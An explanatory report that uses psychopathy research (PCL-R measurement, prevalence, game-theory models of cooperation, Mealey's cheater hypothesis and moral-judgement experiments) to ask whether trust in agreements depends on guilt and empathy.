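# Psychopathy as evidence on trusting people who lack typical moral emotions

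## What psychopathy is, how it is measured, and what it can test about trust

Psychopathy is a pattern of personality that combines charm, lying and manipulation with shallow emotion, little guilt or empathy, and an impulsive, often antisocial way of life. It varies by degree. Researchers have studied it mostly in prisons and secure hospitals, but people with strong psychopathic traits also take jobs, sign leases and borrow money under the same contracts, references and audits as everyone else. Their record is therefore evidence on how far trust in such arrangements depends on moral emotions, the feelings tied to other people's welfare or to one's own wrongdoing, such as guilt, remorse and compassion. If people keep promises mainly because breaking them feels bad, those who feel little guilt should break more of them. But if the main reason is what they would lose by breaking them, someone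 without guilt who can foresee that loss should keep promises about as well as anyone else.

Using this evidence requires knowing what researchers mean by "psychopathy", and they do not agree. In *Psychopathy Deconstructed and Reconstructed*, Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues (2014) described a field long "beset by confusion and contention" over the condition's boundaries and features. They attributed much of this to the field's separation from the ordinary psychology of personality.

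### From the mask of sanity to the checklist

The modern concept of psychopathy comes from *The Mask of Sanity*, which the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley published in 1941. His patients talked sensibly, had no delusions and made an excellent impression. They also lied, stole for very little gain and threw away whatever they had begun to succeed at. Cleckley attributed this to an emotional deficit that the patients themselves could not see, and compared it to colour blindness. Someone born without colour vision can learn to use colour words correctly and never discover what is missing.

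Noba's *Psychopathy*, a teaching module for students, describes Cleckley's 16 criteria for the condition. Some were signs of apparent good health, such as charm and an absence of nervousness. The rest covered irresponsible behaviour and a lack of remorse, sincerity and love. Cleckley did not regard these patients as inherently cruel or violent, and a few of the case histories concerned doctors, professors and businessmen. Writers who worked with criminals described psychopaths as colder. In 1964, for example, McCord and McCord put "guiltlessness" and "lovelessness" at the centre of the condition.

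The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare turned Cleckley's description into a rating scale for prisoners. The first version appeared in 1980 and the revised one, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), in 1991, with a second edition of its manual in 2003. Moving from the hospital to the prison changed the concept. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) notes that crime and a deviant way of life weigh more heavily in the PCL-R than they did for Cleckley. The PCL-R also has hardly any items for good adjustment, which in Noba's account leaves its high scorers closer to the McCords' cold offender than to Cleckley's affable patient. This is awkward for the study of trust, because the most instructive person to study would be a plausible colleague with a clean record, and a rater using the PCL-R is unlikely to give that person a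 high score.

### What goes into a PCL-R score

A trained rater interviews the person, reads the files, and scores 20 items: 0 if the item does not apply, 1 if it applies somewhat, and 2 if it definitely applies. Totals run from 0 to 40, and the manual recommends 30 as the threshold for diagnosing psychopathy. Raters need the files because the interviewee may well be lying, but the files often contain little information. In *Psychopathic Traits in Adult versus Adolescent Males*, Ngo, Neumann and colleagues (2024) scored 813 men in New Mexico prisons. Just over half had at least one item that the raters could not score for lack of information, so the researchers estimated those men's totals from the remaining items.

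Statistical analyses sort the items into two factors, each with two facets. The grouping below follows the list in *Psychopathy among prisoners in England and Wales* (Coid, Yang and colleagues, 2009).

| Factor | Facet | Items | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpersonal | Superficial charm; grandiose sense of self-worth; pathological lying; manipulativeness | 8 |
| 1 | Affective | Lack of remorse or guilt; shallow affect; callousness or lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility | 8 |
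| 2 | Lifestyle | Need for stimulation; parasitic lifestyle; no realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility | 10 |
| 2 | Antisocial | Poor behavioural controls; early behavioural problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility | 10 |
| Neither | None | Promiscuous sexual behaviour; many short marital relationships | 4 |

Only the affective facet is about feeling, and one of its items, failure to accept responsibility, concerns what people say about their own actions. The antisocial facet and the items on lying and manipulation record conduct, and the lifestyle items largely do too.

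A man could score zero on all four affective items and still total 32 points, two above the diagnostic threshold. Such men are probably rare, since people who score high on one facet tend to score high on the others, but a high total is a poor guide to how much guilt a particular person feels. The New Mexico prisoners averaged 7.2 of the 10 antisocial points and under 3.7 of the 8 affective points.

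Cooke, Michie and Skeem (2007), in *Understanding the structure of the Psychopathy Checklist*, objected that the checklist mixes a personality disorder with criminal behaviour. They were criticising a British programme for offenders with "dangerous and severe personality disorder", which used the PCL-R to choose its inmates. The programme's criteria required a functional link between the disorder and future crime, and a score based partly on past crime is a poor way to show one. Ngo and colleagues disagree, arguing that the antisocial facet captures an early, persistent and varied tendency to break rules, which is different from criminality as such. That may be a fair defence of the facet as a description of personality, but it is less helpful for a study of trust, because one of the items, revocation of conditional release, records a broken agreement.

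### Neighbouring diagnoses and the missing feelings

Psychopathy is not a separate diagnosis in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American psychiatric handbook. The first two editions followed Cleckley's concept of psychopathy, but the third replaced it with antisocial personality disorder. Clinicians diagnose this disorder largely from behaviour, such as fighting, lying, stealing and truancy in childhood, then rule-breaking, aggression and irresponsibility in adult life. The change was meant to make diagnosis more reliable, but it removed most of the emotional criteria, so a person can qualify and still feel a good deal of guilt.

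*Executive functions in psychopathy*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), notes that most people diagnosed with psychopathy also meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, but the reverse is not true. Researchers still confuse the two. For example, *Violence Under Control*, a paper on women convicted of violent crimes, calls antisocial personality disorder the scientific name for psychopathy. Because antisocial personality disorder is the broader diagnosis, results for everyone who has it are weak evidence about people who lack guilt.

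Callous-unemotional traits, a narrower concept used for children, come closer to this report's question. They are low empathy, little guilt or remorse, shallow feeling, and unconcern about performance at school and elsewhere. Parents or teachers often rate the child on them. Based on these traits, a clinician can add the words "with limited prosocial emotions" to a diagnosis of conduct disorder, the childhood diagnosis for serious and persistent rule-breaking. Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo observe in *Psychopathy and dangerousness* that the standard adult diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder has no matching label for psychopathy.

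"Lack of empathy" can also mean two things. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy is sharing the feeling or being moved by it. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* pooled 42 studies and found that people with more psychopathic traits were worse at working out what others think or feel. This complicates the familiar picture, in which the psychopathic person has plenty of cognitive empathy and almost no affective empathy. *Dark Empaths and Intimate Partner Violence* treats cognitive empathy as a neutral capacity, which people can use to help or to exploit. Someone who can foresee how a partner will react to being cheated can cheat more effectively, but also has a reason to think twice about it.

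### Questionnaires

Full PCL-R ratings take hours and require files that exist mainly for prisoners and patients. Outside institutions, researchers usually hand people a questionnaire. Three come up often:

- The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale has one set of items for "primary" psychopathy, roughly selfishness and callousness, and another for the impulsive, "secondary" kind.
- The Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI) runs to 154 items in its revised form. Most of its subscales fall under two headings, fearless dominance and self-centred impulsivity.
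- The Short Dark Triad has 27 items, nine each for psychopathy, narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and Machiavellianism (cynical, strategic manipulation).

None of these questionnaires is a substitute for the PCL-R. The two PPI factors are uncorrelated, and people high in fearless dominance report more well-being and less anxiety, so a raised PPI total can reflect boldness in someone with an ordinary conscience. The psychopathy items of the Short Dark Triad tend to cover revenge, recklessness and hostility, and have little to do with guilt. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* reports correlations of 0.19 to 0.79 between totals on different questionnaires, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Their correlations with PCL totals range from about 0.29 to 0.44, and the overlap is weakest for the traits that matter most here.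 Some work finds that questionnaires and clinical ratings share under 3% of their variance on Factor 1.

Part of the problem is that a questionnaire relies on the honesty of people whom the theory describes as liars. The same paper cites evidence that participants with psychopathic traits are better than others at faking their answers when they want to make a good impression. A student with a high questionnaire score and a prisoner with a PCL-R score of 32 may also have little in common, so a result for one can't be assumed to apply to the other.

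### How common it is

Psychopathy is usually estimated to affect about 1% of the general population and up to 25% of prisoners. *Psychopathy* (2021), a review article, gives both figures, and Gillespie and colleagues credit them to Hare's 2003 manual. But Sanz-García and colleagues trace the prison figure to the 1991 manual, where 25% of 1,200 men in Canadian prisons scored 30 or more. By their account, the 2003 manual's figure is 15.7%, based on 5,408 men in North American prisons.

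Elsewhere the share is often lower still. In a 1997 sample drawn from every prison in England and Wales, Coid and colleagues found that 7.7% of men and 1.9% of women scored 30 or above. Some researchers argue that the threshold should be lower in Britain because raters there give lower scores for the same degree of psychopathy. Others, including Hare, reply that a score of 30 means about the same in both places. The choice of threshold greatly affects how many prisoners count as psychopathic. In a representative Spanish prison sample, *Comparison between the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality* reported that 39% of inmates were psychopathic at a threshold of 25 and 14% at 30. Most of the evidence points to a continuum, with no natural gap between psychopaths and everybody else that would make one threshold the correct one.

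The figure for the general public is based on less evidence. *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009) reported 0.6% among 638 people in Great Britain, using a shorter screening version of the checklist and a cut-off of 13, which in other studies marks only a "subclinical" level. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples with 11,497 people and found 4.5% overall. Studies using the PCL-R or its offshoots averaged 1.2%, with a margin of error from zero to 3.7%, while studies using other instruments averaged 5.4%. Some of those other studies set a low threshold. Two counted students as psychopathic if they scored 3 or more on half of Levenson's 16 primary items. The higher figures for executives, which come up in the discussion of workplaces, call for the same caution. "About 1%" is a reasonable but rough guess for severe psychopathy as the PCL-R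 defines it.

### Trust, reliance and the experiment nobody can run

Relying on someone means acting on the expectation that they will do something, whatever their reason. Trusting them means relying on them while also expecting goodwill, conscience or the commitment itself to motivate them, and accepting the risk that it will not. The philosopher Annette Baier illustrated the difference in 1986 with Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they would have felt disappointed, but they could hardly have felt betrayed. Trustworthiness is a quality of the person being trusted, a disposition to do what others count on them to do, because others count on it, even when nobody is checking.

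Many institutions can function on reliance alone. A bank that holds a house as security has little need for the borrower to have a conscience. An employer who hands over the cash box and counts it once a month is more exposed, because something has to keep the employee honest between counts. That could be guilt, habit, reputation or self-interest, and we cannot tell which from a record of kept agreements alone.

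Researchers cannot remove guilt from a random half of the population and measure how that affects whether people keep their agreements. Psychopathy looks like the next best thing, a natural experiment, in which people differ in moral emotion without researchers assigning the difference. The ideal comparison would be between two groups that differed only in moral emotion. They would be alike in intelligence, self-control, upbringing, income and past conduct, and would be bound by the same agreements with the same odds of getting caught. Any difference in how often they kept their promises would then be due to moral emotion. Researchers could also vary the odds of detection. If guilt matters mainly where enforcement is weak, the difference between the groups should grow as those odds fall.

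Real samples fall short of this in four ways, beginning with where researchers find them. Psychopathy research has drawn overwhelmingly on male prisoners in North America, mostly in medium and high security, as Coid and colleagues complain. People who feel no guilt but keep their agreements out of prudence are seldom in prison, so callousness may look more harmful than it is. Comparisons within a prison can make it look less harmful than it is, because the low scorers have also broken the law and may differ less from the high scorers than they would outside.

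Callous people also tend to be impulsive. In the English and Welsh survey, the affective facet correlated more closely with the lifestyle facet (0.54) than with the interpersonal one (0.44). A callous man who defaults on a loan may not be troubled by it, but he may also have spent the money the day he got it and been unable to repay it whatever he felt. Researchers can adjust for impulsivity statistically, but the adjusted result describes callous people who are not impulsive, and the sample may contain very few of them.

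The PCL-R score also counts past conduct, including parole violations. When a follow-up study finds that high scorers violate parole more often, it has partly found that people who violated parole before do it again. Psychologists call this problem criterion contamination. Leaving out the antisocial facet only partly solves it, because other facets include pathological lying and irresponsibility, which are themselves forms of untrustworthiness.

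Finally, high scorers may not actually lack guilt. Raters infer a lack of remorse from an interview and a file, which is easy to do when the file is full of harm, and laboratory tests of the supposed deficit have given mixed results. This doubt matters most when high scorers behave well. Imprisonment, impulsivity and the inclusion of past conduct in the score mostly make people without guilt look less reliable than they are, so it would be striking if high scorers kept their agreements as well as other people do. But if those high scorers feel more guilt than their ratings imply, the finding would be no evidence that agreements can hold without guilt.

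## Theory: when an agent without guilt or empathy keeps its word

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose. It can partly answer whether agreements can hold without guilt, because it lets us calculate what a purely selfish person would do under given incentives. Two of its standard games, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, cover most of what matters about keeping one's word.

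### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, ran the game in two Greek prisons. Each player earned 7 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 9 and the cooperator 1. Inmates with higher questionnaire scores for psychopathy cooperated less.

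Defecting earns 2 more whatever the other player does: 9 instead of 7 against a cooperator, and 3 instead of 1 against a defector. Two selfish players who meet once will therefore both defect and earn 3 each, though they would have earned 7 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game changes the calculation, because a defector can now lose the partner's future cooperation. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. The force of that threat depends on the player's discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one point in the next round. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the relationship will end before the next round. The two courses are worth:

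- Cooperating throughout: 7 + 7δ + 7δ² + … = 7/(1 − δ)
- Defecting now: 9 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 9 + 3δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 7 ≥ 9(1 − δ) + 3δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ (9 − 7)/(9 − 3) = 1/3. A selfish player with a δ of 0.5 cooperates, because cooperating yields 14 and defecting yields 12. With a δ of 0.2, the same selfish player defects, because cooperating yields 8.75 and defecting yields 9.75.

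A patient enough player has reason to cooperate without feeling any guilt, but guilt reduces the patience needed. If cheating a cooperative partner feels as bad as losing one point, the threshold drops from 1/3 to 1/5. If it feels as bad as losing two points or more, the player has no reason to cheat a cooperator even in a single meeting.

The threshold of 1/3 also assumes that the partner notices every defection. If the partner notices each one only with probability q, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 2q), which is 1/2 when the chance of being caught is one in two and about 0.83 when it is one in ten. If the partner can never notice, no amount of patience is enough. The punishment must also reach the right person, and a cheat who can move on to partners who have never heard of him is effectively playing a series of one-off games. A known end date also weakens cooperation, because a selfish player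 will defect in the last round, and a partner who foresees this has less reason to cooperate in the round before it.

### The trust game

In most situations that require trust, one person hands something over first and then has to wait, whereas the two players in a prisoner's dilemma are in the same position. In the trust game that Balafoutas and colleagues used, if the first player (the truster) refuses to deal, both players get €10. If the truster goes ahead, the total doubles to €40, and the second player (the trustee) can either honestly split it into €20 each or dishonestly keep €35 and leave the truster €5.

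A selfish trustee who will never meet the truster again keeps the €35. A truster who foresees this refuses, and both end up with €10. Usually, though, the truster does not know what sort of person the trustee is. If p is the chance that the trustee will split the money, trusting earns 20p + 5(1 − p) euros on average, which is at least €10 when p ≥ (10 − 5)/(20 − 5) = 1/3. The threshold in the prisoner's dilemma was also 1/3, but this is a coincidence, because that threshold applied to a player's own patience and this one applies to the probability that someone else will split the money.

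A truster earns the same whether the trustee splits the money out of conscience or out of fear for his reputation. Trusting can also be worthwhile when many trustees cheat. If a quarter of trustees always kept the €35 and the rest always split the money, trusters would still earn €16.25 on average.

Repetition can keep a selfish trustee honest, but the trustee must be more patient than in the prisoner's dilemma. If the truster comes back every round until the first betrayal and then refuses to trust again, the trustee can have €20 in every round, or €35 now and €10 in each round after that. Honesty pays at least as well as betrayal if the trustee's discount factor δ is at least (35 − 20)/(35 − 10) = 0.6. The same person, with a δ of 0.5, would cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but betray the truster here.

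### Missing guilt and missing patience

An agent without guilt can therefore be reliable if it is patient, if others can identify it and remember what it did, and if they are likely to catch it cheating. The table shows how guilt and patience work in three situations, assuming the penalty is larger than the gain from cheating.

| Situation | Patient, no guilt | Impatient, strong guilt | Impatient, no guilt |
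|---|---|---|---|
| Certain penalty, at once | Keeps the agreement | Keeps the agreement | Keeps the agreement |
| Certain penalty, much later | Keeps the agreement | Keeps the agreement | Breaks it |
| No chance of detection | Breaks it | Keeps the agreement | Breaks it |

Lack of guilt and lack of patience are separate deficits, but a total PCL-R score combines them because it adds up ratings for lack of remorse, impulsivity and lack of long-term goals.

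In *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy*, West, Psederska and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these strands in 479 people in Bulgaria, more than half of them former substance users. Interviewers rated psychopathy with a 12-item screening version of the checklist. Participants also made 27 choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how steeply each person discounted the future. At the sample's average rate, a sum due in 30 days was worth about a third of its face value today.

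Steep discounting was most closely linked to the interpersonal facet, which covers charm and deceit. The affective facet, which includes lack of remorse, was linked more to general impulsiveness and to acting rashly under strong emotion. So even the facet closest to a lack of guilt was linked to some impulsiveness, at least in a sample with this much past drug use.

Many researchers divide psychopathy into a primary kind, marked by low anxiety and shallow feeling, and a secondary kind, marked by anxiety and volatility, in which people may feel a good deal. *The Emotionally Sensitive Child-Adverse Parenting Experiences-Allostatic (Over)Load (ESCAPE-AL) Model* reports that several studies of young people have found more impulsivity in the secondary kind, though others have found no difference. If the majority are right, the people who feel the least guilt are not the most impulsive, and a study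 that combines the two kinds will obscure the difference that matters most for trust.

### Cheating that pays while it is rare

In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), the psychologist Linda Mealey offered an evolutionary explanation for why people without guilt would exist if cooperation is so beneficial. She regarded "sociopaths", by her estimate 3 to 4% of men and under 1% of women, as specialists in cheating.

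Her argument starts from the economist Robert Frank's idea that social emotions are "commitment devices". Guilt makes cheating unpleasant and affection makes cooperation pleasant, so people cooperate even when cheating would benefit them more in the short term. Cooperating benefits them in the long run because it earns them a good reputation. The feelings also show in the face and voice, which helps people choose partners who are likely to cooperate.

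Once people rely on such signs, however, cheats can gain by faking them. Over time, both the faking and the ability to detect it improve. A cheat does well while most people are cooperative and unwary. As cheats multiply, they meet each other more often and their victims grow suspicious, so cheating becomes less successful. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Mealey expected it to leave a small, lasting minority of cheats in every society.

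The trust game roughly illustrates this. A dishonest trustee makes €35 and an honest one €20, as long as trusters keep trusting. Trusters should stop once more than two-thirds of trustees are dishonest, and then everybody gets €10. But sociopaths make up far less than two-thirds of the population, so something else must be keeping their numbers down. Mealey proposed memory, exclusion and punishment. She suggested that in a small, close-knit community, a sociopath does some damage, gets a bad reputation and moves somewhere new.

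Mealey also distinguished two kinds of sociopath. Primary sociopaths cannot feel the social emotions, largely for genetic reasons, and are equally rare in every culture and social class. Secondary sociopaths feel guilt and affection, but they have a milder predisposition and turn to cheating after a deprived or chaotic childhood. Their numbers rise and fall with social conditions.

She advised treating society as another player in the game when dealing with primary sociopaths. Society should catch cheats often, remember them and retaliate quickly, because a sociopath judges the risk by what has actually happened to cheats and has no exaggerated fear of being caught. She cited a 1993 report by the US National Research Council, which found that raising the probability of imprisonment by 50% cut crime twice as much as doubling sentence lengths.

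Mealey's primary sociopath weighs gains and losses coolly but gives little weight to any consequence that is not immediate. An equally cool person who cared more about later consequences would pass the one-third test and cooperate with a regular partner. Her sociopath cheats someone he will meet again at least as much because he neglects the future as because he lacks guilt.

### Objections and later evidence

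Mealey's article appeared with dozens of commentaries, many of them critical. Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, objected that a single trait in a single population cannot have two different evolutionarily stable strategies. If two mechanisms are at work, primary and secondary sociopathy must be separate traits, but Mealey had placed them on one continuum. Crusio also thought the genetic evidence was thin, because even the best of it, a heritability of about 0.6, meant that genes and environment explained roughly equal parts of the differences between people. He dismissed the genetic side of the model as "elaborate speculation".

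*Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995) found that Mealey blurred the two kinds of sociopath when she turned to data. For example, she used findings on chronic criminals as evidence about primary sociopaths, even though she had said earlier that as few as a third of such criminals might be sociopaths.

Two years later, the same journal printed a second round of commentary with Mealey's replies, *Commentary on Linda Mealey (1995), The sociobiology of sociopathy* (Stoltenberg, Hernandez Cruz and colleagues, 1997). Scott Stoltenberg argued that heritability figures mean little when genes and environment interact, as Mealey's own sources showed they did. Mealey replied that her model rested on its theoretical arguments and would stand without those figures. If she is right, his objection doesn't undermine the model, but the model has less data to support it.

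Joseph Hernandez Cruz argued that someone who understands other people only as instruments would find it hard to predict when a partner was about to become furious or vengeful, and so would keep provoking retaliation. Mealey agreed that psychopathy is risky and that "many psychopaths are utter failures", but said that the intelligent ones manage better. This concession is important because if many people without guilt misjudge the consequences of cheating, institutions cannot count on penalties alone to keep them honest.

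Later theorists have tried to strengthen the model. In a single prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the better choice for each player, so a population playing it would end up consisting entirely of cheats. Colman and Wilson (1997), in *Antisocial personality disorder*, instead used the game of Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst result for both players. Their simulated population settled at a fixed share of habitually antisocial people. With suitable payoffs, that share matched the known prevalence of antisocial personality disorder, but the match is limited evidence because they could choose the payoffs. Their more useful result is that if people copy successful behaviour instead of inheriting it, locking up antisocial people makes room for others to take their place.

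*Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (Balbuena, Kolla and Logan, 2026) tested the idea with a computer simulation. The researchers measured how often students with high and low psychopathy scores defected in a 40-round prisoner's dilemma and used those rates to program two strategies. A third strategy, "tit-for-tat", cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. Strategies that earned more became more common in the next generation. Tit-for-tat drove both student strategies to extinction, but when the researchers replaced it with a less cooperative variant, the high-psychopathy strategy won. Consistent retaliation combined with a readiness to cooperate was enough to eliminate the more psychopathic style of play, though a modest reduction in that readiness reversed the result. The simulation could not end in the small permanent minority that Mealey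 expected, because it ran until only one strategy was left.

Evidence from real populations is mixed on whether psychopathy is a cheating strategy. Ene, Wong and Salali reviewed the evidence in *Is it good to be bad?* (2022) and found some support, since psychopathy is uncommon and people with more psychopathic traits tend to cooperate less in experiments. Neither fact is strong evidence, because both could also be true if psychopathy were simply a disorder. Ene and colleagues also note that fixed cheating types are well documented in fish and insects but not in highly social species. For example, some male bluegill sunfish are large and guard nests, while others are small and sneak in to mate. Psychopathic traits vary by degree, with no separate class of cheats, and genes seem to make people vulnerable to psychopathy without directly causing it.

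Ene and colleagues give more attention to an alternative, that psychopathic traits are a response to a harsh and unpredictable childhood, which favours quick returns over long-term investment. On that account, impatience is central to psychopathy. Crusio (2004), in *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, also argued that at least one other hypothesis explained Mealey's data equally well. Mealey's model is best read as showing that cheating could survive at low levels, and there is little reason to think it explains why psychopathy exists.

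### What philosophers have made of psychopathy

Philosophers have mostly been interested in psychopathy as a test of whether morality rests on feeling or reason. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement, or the motivation to act on it, depends on emotion, while rationalists hold that it depends on the ability to recognise and act on reasons. Heidi Maibom, who has argued for the rationalist side, reviews the dispute in *What Can Philosophers Learn from Psychopathy?* (2018).

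In the best-known sentimentalist reading, Shaun Nichols argued in 2004 that ordinary morality combines knowledge of a set of rules with a motivation that comes from empathy or something like it. On his account, psychopaths know the rules, but other people's suffering does not motivate them to obey. He drew on the psychologist James Blair, who had proposed in 1995 that psychopaths lack a mechanism that normally inhibits violence. Blair later accepted that their decision-making is also impaired, but he still considered their weak response to other people's distress central.

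Rationalists start from that poor decision-making. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that psychopaths do not properly grasp what it is to have a goal, or that having one gives them reasons to do some things and avoid others. Maibom proposed more modestly in 2005 that psychopathic people become so fixed on a goal that they overlook other considerations, including moral rules and the welfare of others.

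Robert Hare tells a story that illustrates the rationalists' view. A man buying beer on his way to a party found he had forgotten his wallet, so he bludgeoned the shopkeeper to avoid paying. He showed no empathy, but even a selfish man with any foresight would have gone home for the wallet. Similarly, in experiments, psychopathic offenders tend to miss information outside the focus of their attention, and they respond less to punishment while pursuing a reward. They are also slow to unlearn a response that is no longer rewarded.

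Maibom now thinks that psychopathy does not settle the argument for either side. She finds Kennett's claim too sweeping, because psychopaths have no general impairment of decision-making, and Nichols's too simple, because they show reduced empathy, not a complete lack of it. Their weak fear of consequences is particularly hard to count for one side, because it fits the rationalist view in leading to bad decisions and the sentimentalist view in being a deficit of emotion.

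These accounts imply different predictions about who repays a loan, although the philosophers did not write them for that purpose. If Nichols is right, people high in psychopathic traits should break their word mainly when they gain from it and nobody is checking. They should look after their own interests as well as anyone else does, and close supervision should make them about as reliable as other people. If Kennett is right, they should also break promises they would benefit from keeping and abandon plans of their own that involve no one else, and heavier penalties would do little to help. If Maibom is right, they should break their word when they are pursuing something else, and a well-timed reminder might help more than a larger fine.

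Sentimentalists and rationalists also differ over what could motivate a person with little empathy to keep a promise. For a sentimentalist like Nichols, such a person might be reliable under the right incentives but would lack the usual motive for keeping a promise without them. A rationalist can allow that someone with little empathy and sound practical reason might keep a promise simply because it was a promise. Kennett argued, for example, that autistic people can have difficulty with empathy and still take their obligations seriously.

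## Laboratory tests of empathy, guilt and moral judgement in psychopathy

Anyone who treats psychopathy as a natural experiment on trust assumes that psychopathic people feel less guilt and empathy than others. Psychologists have tested this with moral dilemmas, films of people in pain, gambling tasks and brain scanners, but they disagree about what the results mean. Some think that psychopathic people lack the capacity for these feelings. Others think that they have the capacity but seldom use it unless something prompts them. Sceptics doubt that psychopathic offenders differ reliably from other offenders. These views predict different reactions to suffering and have different implications for trust.

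| View | Response when just watching someone suffer | Response when asked to empathise | Consequence for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capacity | Weak | Weak | Something other than feeling must keep them to their word |
| Capacity without default use | Weak | Normal | Reminders of what others stand to lose might help |
| No reliable difference | Normal | Normal | Their conduct is no evidence about people without guilt |

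The table is about empathy because most of the experiments test it. Few measure guilt directly, although guilt is the feeling most closely tied to breaking a promise.

### Moral rules and conventions

In 1995 James Blair, the psychologist whose work Nichols drew on, gave psychopathic patients a test that developmental psychologists had designed for children. It tests whether people distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that are wrong only because someone in charge forbids them. Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three can do this. They agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but they say pulling someone's hair would be wrong even with the teacher's permission.

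The experimenter describes a misdeed and asks whether it was all right, how bad it was and why. The experimenter then asks whether it would have been all right if the teacher had said that anyone could do it. People who grasp the distinction say that talking in class would then be all right but that pulling hair would still be wrong.

*Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* reports that Blair's participants were patients in psychiatric hospitals whom the law classed as having "Psychopathic Disorder". This small group had trouble distinguishing moral wrongs, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. They tended to insist that nothing on the list was acceptable, whoever allowed it. This was surprising, because someone to whom other people's pain means nothing should make the opposite mistake and treat hitting as a breach of the rules that a teacher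 can permit.

A patient hoping to leave a secure hospital has good reason to condemn everything, so these answers may reflect caution more than confusion. But a patient who could see the distinction might have done better to fake the normal pattern. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) raised two further doubts. The patients heard stories meant for children, so it is unclear how they would have done on an adult version. Also, young offenders with psychopathic traits make the opposite mistake, calling most acts permissible, and it is hard to see why the same emotional deficit would make adults too strict and adolescents too lenient.

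In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a forced choice between the two kinds of wrong, so nobody could play safe by calling every act a moral wrong. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, though IQ did. Some individual facets of psychopathy also predicted performance, so the task may still pick up a narrower deficit. But Aharoni and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. Their conclusion carries some extra weight because Kiehl also proposed a leading theory that traces psychopathy to faulty brain circuits.

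To be trusted, a person must at least be able to tell a broken promise from a breach of etiquette. Someone who could not would hardly understand what they were agreeing to. The forced-choice test gives little reason to think that psychopathic people lack this ability.

### Knowing and caring

Cima and colleagues tested harder cases with 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, identified using a PCL-R threshold of 26, 23 other offenders there, and 35 healthy men from outside. Each man read 21 dilemmas in which harming one or more people would bring some benefit, usually to others. Seven were "impersonal", such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The other 14 were "personal", such as pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Most people accept the switch more readily than the push, and a common explanation is that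 they feel an aversion to hurting someone directly. If that is right, someone without the aversion should accept the push more readily than most people do.

The psychopathic offenders, the other offenders and the healthy men all accepted the impersonal harms more often than the personal ones, and the groups did not differ significantly on either. The men also filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how important it is to keep a promise to a friend. The psychopathic offenders averaged 276 points, against 286 for the healthy men and 290 for the other offenders, again with no significant difference. In a separate stress test, however, only the psychopathic offenders showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care.

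The first half of that conclusion has more support than the second, because the study did not measure caring. A flat hormonal response to stress suggests that a man stays calm under pressure, but he may still care about a friend he has let down. On 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas in which the harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic offenders approved of it more often than the comparison groups, and on four of those the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. But there were only 14 men in the psychopathic group, so the study could not reliably detect an average difference much smaller than a full standard deviation.

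The wording of the question is also a problem. The men answered a "Would you" question, which asks about conduct rather than right and wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found a difference in what people would choose but not in what they judged to be right. If that is correct, Cima and colleagues asked the question most likely to reveal a difference, and might have found one in a larger sample.

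*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. On sacrificial dilemmas like the footbridge, psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with the unusual answer, sacrificing one person to save several. The paper also pooled tests of moral reasoning based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's work. In a typical test, participants explain whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and reasons based on general principles score higher than reasons based on avoiding punishment. Psychopathy correlated at 0.10 with atypical reasoning on these tests.

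These effects are small. With a correlation of 0.16, about 55% of the people in the top half for psychopathy would also be in the top half for unusual answers, compared with 50% if there were no connection. The Dutch hospital study had groups so small that it would miss an effect of that size about five times in six, so its null result is compatible with the pooled figure. It is also debatable whether the unusual answer is a moral failing, since a utilitarian would recommend sacrificing one person to save five.

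Marshall and colleagues separately analysed nine samples in which 4,294 people reported which of five moral concerns mattered to them: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. They found preliminary evidence that more psychopathic people have different moral priorities. In a large online study and a study of offenders, more psychopathic people gave less weight to harm and fairness in particular, though a third study found that they cared less about all five. For a lender, a borrower's weak concern for fairness is probably more worrying than any judgement about trolley problems.

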